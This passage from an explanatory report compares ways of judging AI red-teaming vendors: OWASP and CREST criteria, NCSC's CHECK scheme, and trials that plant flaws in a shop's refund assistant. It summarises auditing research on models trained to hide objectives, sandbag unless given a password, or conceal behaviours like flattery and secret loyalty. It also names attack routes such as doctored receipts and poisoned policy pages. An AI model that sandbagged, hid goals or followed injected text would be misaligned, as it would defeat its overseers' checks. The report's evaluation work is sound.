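These metrics describe the system, and most will look good if the vendor's attacks are poor. None estimates the vendor's detection rate. The MCP measure comes closest, but it counts the parts of the system that testers tried, not the flaws they found.

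OWASP also warns against scores that nobody can explain or reproduce. If the assistant gets 82 out of 100, the shop should be able to see how many points the doctored receipt lost it. The assistant should also get roughly the same score if the vendor repeats the test.

The German firm usd, which sells penetration tests, criticised the guide two weeks after it came out. Its *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026) argues that the division into simple and advanced systems is too broad, because even a plain chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. For example, a manager might choose the questions for simple systems when assessing the shop's assistant because customers see a chat window, even though the assistant pays refunds. Buyers can avoid this mistake by classifying a system by what it has permission to do.

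usd also says that the guide gives too much prominence to automated tools and lacks a view of the whole system, including its web pages, databases and user permissions. The firm has an interest in both complaints, since it sells manual tests of whole systems. The first is hard to square with OWASP's emphasis on human verification of serious findings. The second has some support from the outdated video component that Microsoft's red team found. A buyer using OWASP's list should add a question about who will test the ordinary software around the model.

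### How CHECK controls a penetration test

Accreditation is much better established for penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission, than for AI red teamers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approves companies to test the systems of public bodies and other sensitive organisations through a scheme called CHECK. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) sets rules for the company, the test and the report.

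Each company must name one person responsible for the service and another responsible for its technical quality. A team leader must be a permanent employee with security clearance, a record of satisfied customers and at least a "Principal" title in security testing from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body. Other team members need clearance and the lower "Practitioner" title. Only registered people may take part, and the report must name the leader accountable for the test. These rules would have made it harder for the vendor in the earlier example to sell a well-known tester's name and send juniors, although NCSC sets no minimum number of hours for the leader.

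Before testing, the testing company and the customer agree on the threats, the parts of the system to test and a realistic amount of time. If the customer asks for a test that the testing company knows won't be useful, the company has to say so and suggest another. The customer can insist, but the report must then record both the advice and the customer's decision. If the shop insisted on testing only the chat window to save money, under a rule like this its directors would read in the report that the testing company had recommended testing the receipts and that the shop had refused.

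The testers must try each agreed threat against each major part of the system and look for all the "obvious potential vulnerabilities" in scope. They may use scanners, but NCSC says relying heavily on them without interpreting the results falls short of the standard. In the report, testers must confirm, wherever possible, that each weakness exists. They must also group similar weaknesses, rate the severity of each one, recommend a solution, and explain any sampling and any restrictions the customer imposed.

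Most of these rules would suit AI red teaming as they stand. Testing each threat against each part, for example, would require the shop's vendor to try refund fraud through receipts and order notes as well as the chat. The word "obvious" is harder to apply to AI. Penetration testers have long lists of known weaknesses, and NCSC refers them to one of OWASP's for web applications. Two AI red-teamers might disagree in good faith on whether hidden text in a photographed receipt was an obvious thing to try in 2024. The standard's November 2024 version has annexes on networks and web applications but none on AI.

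Unlike most AI vendors, CHECK companies are also subject to inspection of their reports. Their customer contracts must allow them to give NCSC a copy of the report, and the technical lead must act on any feedback. An NCSC specialist who reads reports from many companies can spot padded findings, missing explanations and raw scanner output far more easily than a customer who buys one test a year. But the specialist sees only the flaws the company found. The standard includes no test with planted flaws, so a well-written report could still pass even if the team missed half the weaknesses.

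### CREST accreditation and tests of banks

CREST was accrediting companies long before it began its work on AI. Abacus (2026), an IT company that gained CREST's penetration-testing accreditation that year, described the process in a press release. It had to provide evidence of how it handles clients' data, and to show that it controls the quality of its work and trains its staff continuously. It also had to supply client references on its professionalism and the depth and quality of its testing. The assessment ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and the company must renew its accreditation every year.

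An assessor can check most of this from documents, and a firm with careless data handling or no training would probably fail. Client references are weaker evidence, because clients rarely know what the testers missed. If an accrediting body relies on clients' opinions of how deeply a firm tested, it gives later buyers a judgement that those clients weren't able to make.

Tests for banks are more demanding. The Bank of England's CBEST scheme is "threat-led", meaning that testers first gather intelligence on who is likely to attack a particular bank and how, then imitate those attackers. According to RegTech Analyst's *Prism Infosec joins elite CBEST group to secure UK banks*, 16 firms are accredited, and CREST administers the accreditation. TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework, takes the same approach to financial firms in the European Union. Financial authorities oversee the testing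 in both schemes, so a bank can't choose a tester simply because it is the cheapest or most reassuring.

A threat-led test of the shop's assistant would begin with the frauds that criminals already commit against online shops. The resulting attack success rate would mean more to the shop than a rate based on a general list of jailbreaks. It would still be a poor guide to the total number of flaws, because the testers would spend their time on the attackers described in the intelligence. There may also be no record of criminals using a technique that is only a few weeks old, which is a problem for tests of AI systems but mostly not for tests of banks' networks.

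### CREST's two AI schemes

CREST launched two AI schemes within a month of each other in 2026, and their names are easy to confuse.

| | AI-Enabled Penetration Testing | Security Testing of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | 28 July 2026 | 25 August 2026 |
| What it concerns | A firm's own use of AI while testing any kind of system | A firm's ability to test systems that contain AI |
| What CREST assesses | Governance, human oversight, transparency and responsible use | Expertise, testers' competence, methods, tools, quality controls and the evidence behind conclusions |
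| Link to CREST's penetration-testing accreditation | An optional addition to it | Applicants must already hold it or apply for both together |
| Take-up by September 2026 | Ten accredited firms | At least one firm had said it would apply |

The first scheme, from CREST, responds to penetration testers' use of AI. CREST's research found that 69% of penetration-testing providers already use AI and 85% expect clients to ask for more openness about it (Simpson, 2026). CREST added company-wide requirements on governance and oversight, and separate requirements for the penetration tests themselves. More than 50 members had started the process by launch day.

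Ten firms had completed CREST's accreditation for AI-enabled pentesting by September. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists them as Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass. The accreditation doesn't show whether these firms are good at attacking chatbots, because a firm could earn it by using AI responsibly to test office networks, without ever having tested an AI system.

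Press coverage adds to the confusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* begins by saying that CREST had added standards "to accredit AI penetration testing services". A shop manager looking for somebody to test an AI assistant could easily take that to mean services that test AI systems.

Firms can also claim too much. Solusec (2026) says in its announcement that the assessment covers how a firm governs its AI, protects clients' data and keeps a qualified person in charge of the work. It also promises clients "faster, more thorough testing, independently verified". CREST may have verified the governance, but verifying that the testing was more thorough would require comparing the flaws found with and without AI.

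Still, the first scheme could protect a red-teaming client from two problems. Solusec's founder, Daly Whyte, complains that firms often sell automated tools under a clever label, or put a client's data into AI tools without understanding where it goes. A buyer whose vendor uses AI to attack the assistant, grade the replies or write the report would want someone to check for both.

### What the accreditation for testing AI covers

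The second scheme, CREST's testing standard, concerns AI red teaming directly. In *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026), CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, distinguishes between offering tests of AI systems and being able to carry them out well. CREST wants firms to test the whole system, including the instructions given to the model, its memory, the documents it retrieves, its tools and any other software that acts on its output. For the shop, that would include the receipts and the payment software. A vendor that only sends stock prompts through a chat window should have difficulty meeting such a standard.

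Assessors also look at the evidence behind a firm's conclusions. Tarre writes that the scheme scrutinizes how a firm reaches its findings as much as the findings themselves. This could lead vendors to keep better logs and check their AI judges, both of which would help later clients. It could also discourage vendors from declaring a system secure after one afternoon of testing.

The launch coverage mentions no practical test in which applicants have to find known flaws in a trial system. According to IoT Insider, CREST assesses testers' competence, methods, quality controls, tools and supporting evidence, among other things. An assessor could judge all of these from CVs, documents and old reports. CREST might still ask for a practical demonstration to assess competence, so a buyer should ask an accredited vendor what its testers had to do, how many flaws the trial system contained and how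 many they found. If the vendor only had to describe its methods, its accreditation shows that CREST found them reasonable on paper.

The scheme covers security, which is narrower than AI red teaming. A hospital worried about dangerous medical advice would still have to check whether an accredited vendor employs doctors.

Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reports that firms outside CREST may apply too, and that the British firm Sentrium Security intends to seek accreditation. But every applicant also needs the penetration-testing accreditation. This requirement makes sense for vendors that will attack databases and payment software along with the model. It is a bigger obstacle for small groups of researchers who are outstanding at jailbreaks but have never tested a network. If the shop insisted on the accreditation, it would exclude them even as partners in a larger team, unless its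 rules allowed subcontractors.

In September, Compare the Cloud's *Ten firms earn first CREST accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing* said the August scheme covered "the reverse direction" and named no firm that had completed it. A vendor that advertised "CREST AI accreditation" at that time might well have meant the July scheme. Buyers should ask for the accreditation's full name, its date and the holder's legal name, then confirm all three with CREST.

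### Government plans and management standards

The UK government considered a wider system for AI assurance, which includes any independent check that an AI system is safe and secure and works as intended. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, and red teaming is only part of what they sell.

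The department considered three ways to raise quality: registering individual professionals, approving the processes they use, and accrediting firms. It chose to start with individuals and leave the other two as longer-term goals, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accreditation body, would accredit firms by checking whether they were competent, impartial and consistent. The chartered accountants' institute, ICAEW, says the main drawback of accreditation is a shortage of technical standards to assess firms against (*Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*).

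There is good reason to be cautious about accrediting AI testers without an agreed method for measuring their work, because the accreditor can only check whether a firm follows its own method. If that method is poor, the firm may follow it perfectly and still miss the same flaws every time.

The UK government also committed to a consortium, a skills framework and a fund for new assurance methods. The consortium, led by BCS, the professional body for computing, has started work. Its tasks include a voluntary code of ethics and a study of what information assurance firms need from the companies they assess, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. The study matters to red-teamers because they often lack access to a system's instructions, logs or settings. The consortium has an initial term of one year, and the government that published the roadmap left office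 in 2026, so accreditation of firms could be a long way off.

The consortium's members include the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the National Physical Laboratory, which is setting up a centre for AI measurement. The laboratory's chief executive, Peter Thompson, wants claims about AI safety to rest on scientifically sound measurement. Of the consortium's aims, this is the most relevant to buyers trying to judge how thorough a test was, because a code of ethics can stop testers from lying about their results but doesn't help them measure how many flaws they missed.

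Vendors may also advertise that they meet ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. BSI was the first body UKAS approved to assess organisations against it. An assessment can show that a vendor has assigned responsibility for its AI tools and reviews their risks. A company that only uses AI to plan deliveries could meet the same standard, so meeting it is weak evidence that a vendor can attack a chatbot.

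### What a minimum standard is worth

Neither NCSC's standard nor Simpson's announcement gives figures on whether approved firms find more flaws than others. How useful accreditation is to a buyer depends on how many weak firms fail the assessment. A calculation with the invented vendors from earlier shows the size of this effect.

Half the vendors in that market are thorough and half are superficial. Suppose an accrediting body rejects 40% of the superficial vendors and 10% of the thorough ones, who test well but keep poor paperwork. Thorough vendors then make up 60% of those accredited. In the example where 80% of systems have a serious flaw, a system with a clean report from a randomly chosen vendor still had a 64% chance of having such a flaw. With a clean report from an accredited vendor, the chance is 60%. If the body instead rejected 90% of the superficial vendors, the chance would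 fall to 40%.

Even the weaker scheme could still help the market. Buyers would pay at most £52,500 when half the vendors were thorough, but they will pay up to £60,000 when 60% are (0.6 × £90,000 + 0.4 × £15,000). A thorough engagement costs £60,000 to deliver, so thorough vendors would then break even before paying for accreditation. A slightly stricter scheme would let them make a profit.

The scheme needs to be hard to pass by writing documents. On the same figures, a superficial vendor that charges £60,000 for an engagement that costs £10,000 to deliver makes £50,000 on each job. It has far more to gain from accreditation than a thorough vendor does, and it can afford to hire a consultant to write excellent policies. Accreditation based mainly on documents may therefore fail Spence's test, which is that a useful qualification is one that only strong candidates find worth getting.

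Accreditation would be harder to buy if it required a practical test. The payment card industry, for example, requires companies that sell security scans to find flaws in a laboratory system before it approves them. But a firm might use its best people for the test and send beginners to clients. Process-based schemes also cover a firm's routine work, because they check its supervision, training and quality control. Buyers need evidence of both test performance and process, and the public descriptions of CREST's AI schemes offer much more about process.

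### Complaints, conflicts of interest and ageing

An accrediting body can also discipline firms that break its rules. One dissatisfied client has little power over a vendor, but a vendor that loses its accreditation could lose many contracts. The threat of discipline should work well against invented findings, leaked data and unapproved subcontractors, because the client can see the problem. It works less well against shallow testing, which the client may never discover. If a fraudster later reveals the receipt problem, the body can at least compare the vendor's log with the agreed scope and look for similar complaints from other clients.

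Who runs the scheme may affect whether members' complaints lead to discipline. Counter Terror Business' *CREST* describes the organisation as both an accreditation body and a trade association, so CREST represents the companies it judges. It developed its AI standards with an industry working group, and Simpson invites the first accredited firms to help shape what comes next. Firms that help write a standard have a reason to prefer requirements they already meet, and a body that expels a large member presumably loses that member's fees.

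Working testers know better than most officials what a good test involves, and careful firms lose business when careless ones hold the same accreditation. Careful firms may well push for stricter rules, but they might also push for rules that keep out newcomers, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. CREST could resolve some of this doubt by publishing how many applicants fail and why. A pass rate near 100% might mean that only good firms apply, but it would give buyers little reason to rely on the accreditation. CHECK has less of this conflict of interest because a government agency approves the companies and can read their reports.

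Any AI standard also risks going out of date. NCSC reviews CHECK between October and December each year and publishes the changes the following February. Yearly updates may be enough for testing office networks, but an AI vendor assessed in September could be using outdated attacks by spring. CREST told IoT Insider that its standards will keep evolving with the technology. But when standards change often, two firms with the same accreditation may have met different requirements, and small firms have to spend more time on paperwork.

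A list of 50 jailbreaks will be out of date within months. A requirement to test every route by which outsiders' text reaches the model lasts longer. It would have covered the doctored receipt before anyone had thought of that attack, and it will still apply when the shop's assistant starts accepting voice messages. Accreditors can put lasting requirements like this in the standard and list current techniques in a separate document that they update more often. CHECK already does something similar by referring web testers to OWASP's separately maintained list.

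For now, the shop would be unwise to require the August accreditation. Even capable firms may not have had time to complete the process, so the shop might receive no bids. It could accept the accreditation in place of answers to some of its questions about governance and quality control, and use the time saved to examine the vendor's logs and past findings. An unaccredited vendor would answer those questions and show the same logs.

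## Testing vendors with planted flaws

A buyer who wants to know how many flaws a vendor misses can plant some before the vendor starts. The test's organiser can then count the planted flaws that don't appear in the vendor's report. An accreditor that only reads a firm's documents can't do this. Laboratories that test blood, water or crime-scene evidence have faced similar checks for decades.

### Proficiency testing in laboratories

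In proficiency testing, an organiser gives several testers the same task with a known answer and compares their results. Suppose an organiser sends 20 laboratories identical bottles of water containing 50 micrograms of lead per litre, and allows for a typical error of 4 micrograms per litre. A laboratory that reports 58 is off by twice the typical error. Organisers commonly accept errors up to that size and fail laboratories whose errors are at least three times the typical error.

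Two international standards cover proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends matching samples to several laboratories and compares their results. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where suitable comparisons exist. ISO/IEC 17043 requires organisers to make sure the samples are alike and stable, and to take precautions against collusion. A test of red-teaming vendors would need the same precautions. Only the scoring would differ, because a vendor either finds a planted flaw or doesn't.

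Laboratories usually know which samples are tests, so they can give them to their best analyst. Some forensic laboratories avoid this with blind tests, which look like ordinary cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl et al., 2020) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center ran such tests between 2015 and 2018. Its quality staff submitted 973 blind samples, and analysts recognised only 51 of them as tests. A buyer could likewise plant flaws in a routine engagement to see how the vendor's usual testers work.

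### The payment card industry's laboratory test

The closest precedent in computer security comes from the payment card industry. Businesses that accept cards hire approved scanning vendors (ASVs) to check their internet-facing systems for weaknesses. To be approved, a vendor must scan a test network that contains deliberate vulnerabilities and misconfigurations, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Become an ASV*.

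The test covers the vendor's scoping and reporting as well as its scanner. Before the scan, a Council representative plays a client by phone to check whether the vendor can work out what it should scan. The vendor then scans the network remotely, submits a detailed report and an executive one, and discusses them in a second call. A vendor that fails learns where it fell short and can pay to try again. After three failures, the Council may impose a waiting period or refuse another test.

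The PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualification Requirements for Approved Scanning Vendors (ASV)* (2017) requires vendors to pass tests run by independent laboratories every year. A vendor that hasn't passed 30 days after its renewal date appears in red on the public list, although it can normally keep working. After 90 days, the Council removes it from the list. The Council has since updated these requirements, so the deadlines may have changed.

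A test for AI vendors could include a telephone call like the one in the PCI Security Standards Council's test of scanning vendors. The organiser would play a shop manager who never mentions that customers can upload receipts, and note whether the vendor asks what they can upload. But a buyer learns much less from a pass than from a detection rate. The council's description of its test gives no pass mark, and a buyer can't tell from two approvals which vendor found more. Scanning is also easier to test than red teaming, because a scanner can look for the same published weaknesses on every network, while a good red team tailors its attacks to the target.

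### Whether AI red-team vendors face such a test

As of early October 2026, no public scheme appears to test AI red-team vendors on planted flaws and report how many they found, though an accreditor could use such a test without advertising it. The coverage of CREST's August accreditation, including Tarre's report, mentions no such test.

Singapore planned to open a similar scheme by the end of September. The Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) dates the announcement to 18 May. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* says that assessors will compare the testing services a firm claims to offer with published guidelines, and examine its track record, finances and capacity. They could use a planted flaw for part of this, but the programme's description doesn't mention one. Accreditation lasts 12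 months and is free, which helps small firms but means that somebody else would have to pay for a test laboratory.

China has a state qualification for firms that provide AI security services, and its information security evaluation centre, CNITSEC, published a guide for applicants in June, *信息安全服务资质申请与维持指南（人工智能安全类一级）* (2026). As with CREST-accredited firms, buyers can ask those with the Singaporean or Chinese credential how many known flaws they had to find to qualify.

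### What researchers have learned from planted flaws

Researchers have planted flaws in language models to find out which investigation methods work. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to misbehave in a hidden way, and another group tries to discover the misbehavior.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example run by Anthropic. The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the systems that grade replies during training, even when this made its answers worse for users. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The fourth could use the model only through its ordinary interface, while the others could also study its internal workings and training data. This limited access may explain the fourth team's failure, so ranking the teams by results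 alone could mislead.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added harmless decoys in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were the decoys, which had distracting habits such as switching languages or using too many double negatives. The investigators had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them.

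The testers caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three harmless models. In a second phase, with 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, they caught the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly. A score that counted only the sandbaggers caught would have given them 50% in the first phase, and would have given 100% to anyone who accused all five models.

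Taylor and colleagues prepared ten models, including five for a practice game, but say they can't estimate a detection rate from ten models and a single team. They also tried other methods after learning the answers, and warn that success at that stage is weak evidence that the investigators could have won. A buyer should be just as sceptical when a vendor sees the list of planted flaws and then says its other tool would have found them.

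The largest set of planted behaviours is in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Some models learned the behaviour from chats that demonstrated it, and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, so there are four versions of each behaviour.

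The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each investigation, it worked within a fixed budget and then made ten guesses, and another model checked whether any of them was right. It ran 16 investigations for each target model and set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best extra tool, which generated varied pieces of text for the target model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%.

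Most of that gain came from the models trained on documents, where success reached 83% to 87% depending on which of two methods the researchers had used to train them not to confess. The gains were much smaller on models trained on chats, and largely disappeared with the stricter method. A trial organiser could therefore make every vendor look better or worse by changing how it planted the same behaviour.

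The choice of behaviours can also reverse a ranking. The table compares the agent using chat alone with the same agent after it read summaries from Petri, a tool that runs long test conversations.

| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Concern for animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
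| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |

If these were two vendors, a trial would favour the Petri user if it tested only the first behaviour and the other vendor if it tested only the second. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the agent, which might use the tool too little or fail to distinguish the evidence from noise. A trial should therefore test the vendor's whole service, as the payment card industry does, and not only its software. These percentages don't estimate any vendor's detection rate, since the investigators were all versions of one AI agent.

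### Planting flaws in the refund assistant

Suppose the online shop wants to choose between two vendors. It asks an independent specialist to organise a trial on copies of the assistant, with dummy customers and a dummy payment ledger. The specialist plants ten flaws of four kinds.

| Kind of flaw | Number | Example | What the vendor must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 3 | A made-up supplier code in the assistant's instructions | The exact code, obtained through a customer's account |
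| Excess tool permission | 3 | A tool that can change any customer's address | A changed address on another dummy account |
| Poisoned document | 2 | An altered page of the returns policy that lets some customers keep the goods | A refund in the ledger, and the page that caused it |
| Hidden trained behaviour | 2 | A model that skips the returns check when a customer mentions a wedding | A refund when the customer mentions a wedding, and none otherwise |

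If the supplier of the shop's model doesn't allow anyone to train it, the organiser may have to put the two trained behaviours into a separate copy of the system that uses an openly available model, and report those results separately. Because the training method affects how hard a behaviour is to find, the organiser could teach one behaviour with sample chats and the other with documents.

Next, the organiser checks that every flaw works on every copy, since a vendor shouldn't be marked down for missing a flaw that never worked. Taylor and colleagues required each sandbagging model to score at least 10 percentage points higher on a test when it received the password, and the difference had to be statistically significant. For the shop, the organiser might try each planted flaw 20 times and record how often it succeeds. The organiser also checks that one flaw doesn't hide another. For example,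 if a planted permission lets the assistant refund anything to anyone, no vendor will need to exploit the altered returns policy to get a refund.

The organiser adds four decoys that look like flaws but aren't. One might be a code marked "internal" that the shop prints on its public website. Another might be a tool called "issue refund" that only sends a request to a staff member.

Vendors should know that the system may contain planted flaws, but not how many, since a vendor that knows there are ten may stop looking after the tenth. Only the organiser and one colleague should have the list, and they should leave a dated copy with a neutral third party. Small details can also give the flaws away. If the altered policy page is the only recently edited file, a vendor that can see file dates can find it without attacking the system.

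Both vendors then get the same accounts, documents, written brief and number of working hours. They should test in the same week, in case the supplier updates the model. In the sandbagging game, the clock started when the investigators received the models, and they could prepare their methods beforehand. The shop could use the same rule but should count time spent writing the report, because a buyer pays for that too.

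### Scoring hits and false alarms

The person who scores the reports should know the list of flaws but not which vendor wrote which report. The organiser also needs to settle the scoring rules before the trial starts. For example, a vendor gets a hit if it changes another customer's address through the planted tool, but not if it only writes "the assistant may have too many permissions".

Without a rule like this, a vendor could score well by guessing. In AuditBench, an investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. If each guess had a 5% chance of being right by luck, and the guesses were independent, at least one of the ten would be right 40% of the time. Counting any correct guess as a success does little harm when every investigator gets ten guesses, but vendors can include as many guesses in their reports as they like.

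The vendors will also report flaws that nobody planted. The organiser repeats each of these attacks on a copy of the assistant without the planted flaws. If the attack works there, the flaw is real and the shop should fix it. If it works only on the trial copy, the planting probably caused the flaw, and the organiser shouldn't count it for or against the vendor.

Suppose the trial produces these results:

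| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found, of 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Decoys reported as flaws, of 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Real flaws found | 12 | 9 |
| Other reports that nobody could confirm | 1 | 25 |

Vendor B raised 28 false alarms. At an hour each and £50 an hour, investigating them would cost the shop £1,400. That is a small price if B also finds serious flaws that A would miss. The false alarms would matter more to a shop with one overworked developer, who might stop reading before reaching the real findings. The organiser should report hits and false alarms separately, because a single combined score would hide this trade-off.

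### Estimating how many real flaws exist

Harlan Mills of IBM proposed in 1972 that software developers could estimate the errors in a program by planting some of their own. If testers find planted and real flaws equally easily, they should find the same share of each:

planted flaws found ÷ all planted flaws = real flaws found ÷ all real flaws

Rearranging this gives the estimate for vendor A:

all real flaws = real flaws found × all planted flaws ÷ planted flaws found = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

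Vendor A found 12 of about 30 real flaws, so about 18 remain. This is the capture-recapture calculation for two teams, with the organiser's list of planted flaws in place of one team's findings. Using planted flaws avoids the problem of two vendors finding the same flaws because they use the same attack library.

Vendor B's results give an estimate of about 13 real flaws (9 × 10 ÷ 7), although both vendors tested the same assistant. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Finding 4 of 10 planted flaws is consistent with a detection rate of 12% to 74% at 95% confidence, so vendor A's 12 real findings imply a total of 16 to 99 real flaws. Vendor B's detection rate could be 35% to 93%, which implies 10 to 26. A total of 20, for example, would fit both results. These ranges account for chance in how many planted flaws each vendor found, but not in how many real ones it found, so the true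 uncertainty is greater.

The planted flaws may also have suited vendor B better than the real ones did. Vendor B found more of the planted flaws than vendor A but fewer of the real ones, which could happen if its team were good at extracting secrets and weak at everything else. If a vendor finds 40% of the planted flaws but only 20% of the real ones, and it finds 12 real flaws, then there are about 60 real flaws in total, but Mills's formula gives an estimate of 30.

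Planted flaws can also help a buyer interpret a clean report, which capture-recapture can't do. In the earlier example, knowing that the vendor finds 90% of serious flaws would cut the risk remaining after a clean report from 64% to 29%. But ten planted flaws are too few to establish that rate, because a vendor that finds all ten might still have a detection rate as low as 69%.

### How many planted flaws a comparison needs

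Suppose two vendors have true detection rates of p₁ and p₂, with an average of p̄. If each faces a separate set of n planted flaws, the usual approximation is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between two equal vendors to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

| True detection rates | Planted flaws needed for each vendor |
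|---|---|
| 90% and 20% | about 7 |
| 70% and 40% | about 42 |
| 70% and 60% | about 356 |

Ten planted flaws are enough to distinguish the thorough vendor in the earlier examples, which finds 90% of serious flaws, from the superficial one, which finds 20%. They aren't enough to prove that a vendor that finds 70% is better than one that finds 40%. The formula is also only approximate when the numbers are as small as 7.

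If both vendors face the same flaws, the shop may need fewer, because some of the luck affects both equally. For instance, if only one flaw in 20 is found by the 40% vendor but missed by the 70% vendor, about 33 flaws are enough instead of 42.

A buyer who has to pick one of two vendors would do well to choose the one that finds more planted flaws, as long as the buyer doesn't treat the result as proof or as a measurement of either vendor's detection rate. If each vendor is tested on ten flaws and the results are independent, a vendor with a true detection rate of 70% finds more than one with a rate of 40% in about 88% of trials. If the true rates are 60% and 50%, the better vendor wins outright in only 59% of trials.

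These figures assume that finding one flaw doesn't help a vendor find another. If five of the ten flaws involve hidden text in receipts, a vendor that thinks to try receipts may find all five, and one that doesn't will miss them all. The trial then depends on fewer than ten separate discoveries. The organiser can reduce this problem by spreading the flaws across different routes and tools.

### Objections to planted flaws

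An organiser can plant only the flaws it thinks of, and the shop may be most worried about the ones nobody has thought of. The organiser could also plant some real flaws that the shop has already repaired. For example, if the shop still has an old version of its file reader, reinstalling it would bring back the doctored receipt problem. Old flaws are more realistic than invented ones, but they give an advantage to any vendor that has tested the shop before. And because somebody has already found them, they are probably easier to find than the flaws that remain. A vendor's score on planted flaws is therefore more likely to overstate its detection rate than to understate it.

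Leaks are hard to prevent once several vendors have taken the same test. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and training data for other researchers to use. Vendors can now practise on those models, so they can't be used as a secret test. A trial organiser would have to replace some of the flaws in every round. It could keep a few old ones to check whether the new set is harder, but only if it tells vendors their totals without naming the flaws they missed. The payment card industry tells failed applicants more than their totals, which helps them improve but also shows them what the test contains.

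Vendors may also train to the test even if no details of it leak. If every trial contains a secret code, vendors will get very good at extracting codes but may neglect to check who can issue refunds. Changing the kinds of flaws as well as the details makes this less worthwhile. Some training to the test would even be useful, because a vendor that starts checking every tool permission in case a trial might include a flawed one will also do it for paying clients.

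Whether a trial is worth its cost depends on how much the buyer plans to spend. Suppose, as before, that a thorough engagement is worth £90,000 and a superficial one £15,000. If a buyer chooses at random between two candidates, each equally likely to be either type, the average value is £52,500. A trial that always identified the better candidate would raise the average to £71,250, since both would still be superficial a quarter of the time. The trial is therefore worth at most £18,750 for one engagement at a fixed price. If it costs £30,000, it makes sense only for a buyer who plans to hire the same vendor at least twice.

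Planted flaws can cause real harm in a live system. A fraudster could find the tool that changes customers' addresses before the vendor does, and an altered returns policy could mislead honest customers. The organiser should therefore plant dangerous flaws only in copies of the system, and delete the copies afterwards. If the shop wants a blind test on the live assistant, it can plant a made-up code that opens nothing, or a dummy customer whose details belong to nobody. These harmless plants test less than dangerous ones would, since a vendor could be good at finding codes but never try to steal a refund. At the end, someone other than the organiser should confirm that every item on the list is gone.

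### A shared scheme or a private trial

A shared scheme could collect enough results to measure detection rates. If an independent laboratory gave each vendor seven new flaws every six months, it would have 42 results per vendor after three years. It could publish a range for each vendor's detection rate, along with its false alarms, and spread the cost among many vendors and buyers. But the vendors' staff and tools would change during that time, so the combined figure might not apply to a vendor's current team. The scheme would also have to use general systems, such as an imaginary bank or travel agent, and a vendor that does well on those may still lack knowledge that a particular buyer needs, such as how refunds work.

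A private trial uses the buyer's own assistant, accounts and documents, and the vendors have no earlier rounds to learn from. It will rarely contain enough flaws to measure a detection rate, and a buyer who designs it badly may never notice. The buyer also can't compare the results with another company's, because the flaws were different. If a shared scheme existed, a buyer could use it to choose three candidates, then use a private trial to choose among them.

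Until then, the shop can plant three harmless flaws in a copy of the assistant before an ordinary engagement, which might take one of its developers a day. If the three are unrelated and about as hard to find as real flaws, a vendor that finds 90% of such flaws has a 97% chance of finding at least two and a 0.1% chance of missing all three. For a vendor that finds 20%, those chances are 10% and about 50%. A vendor that misses all three should have to explain its logs before the shop pays the final invoice.
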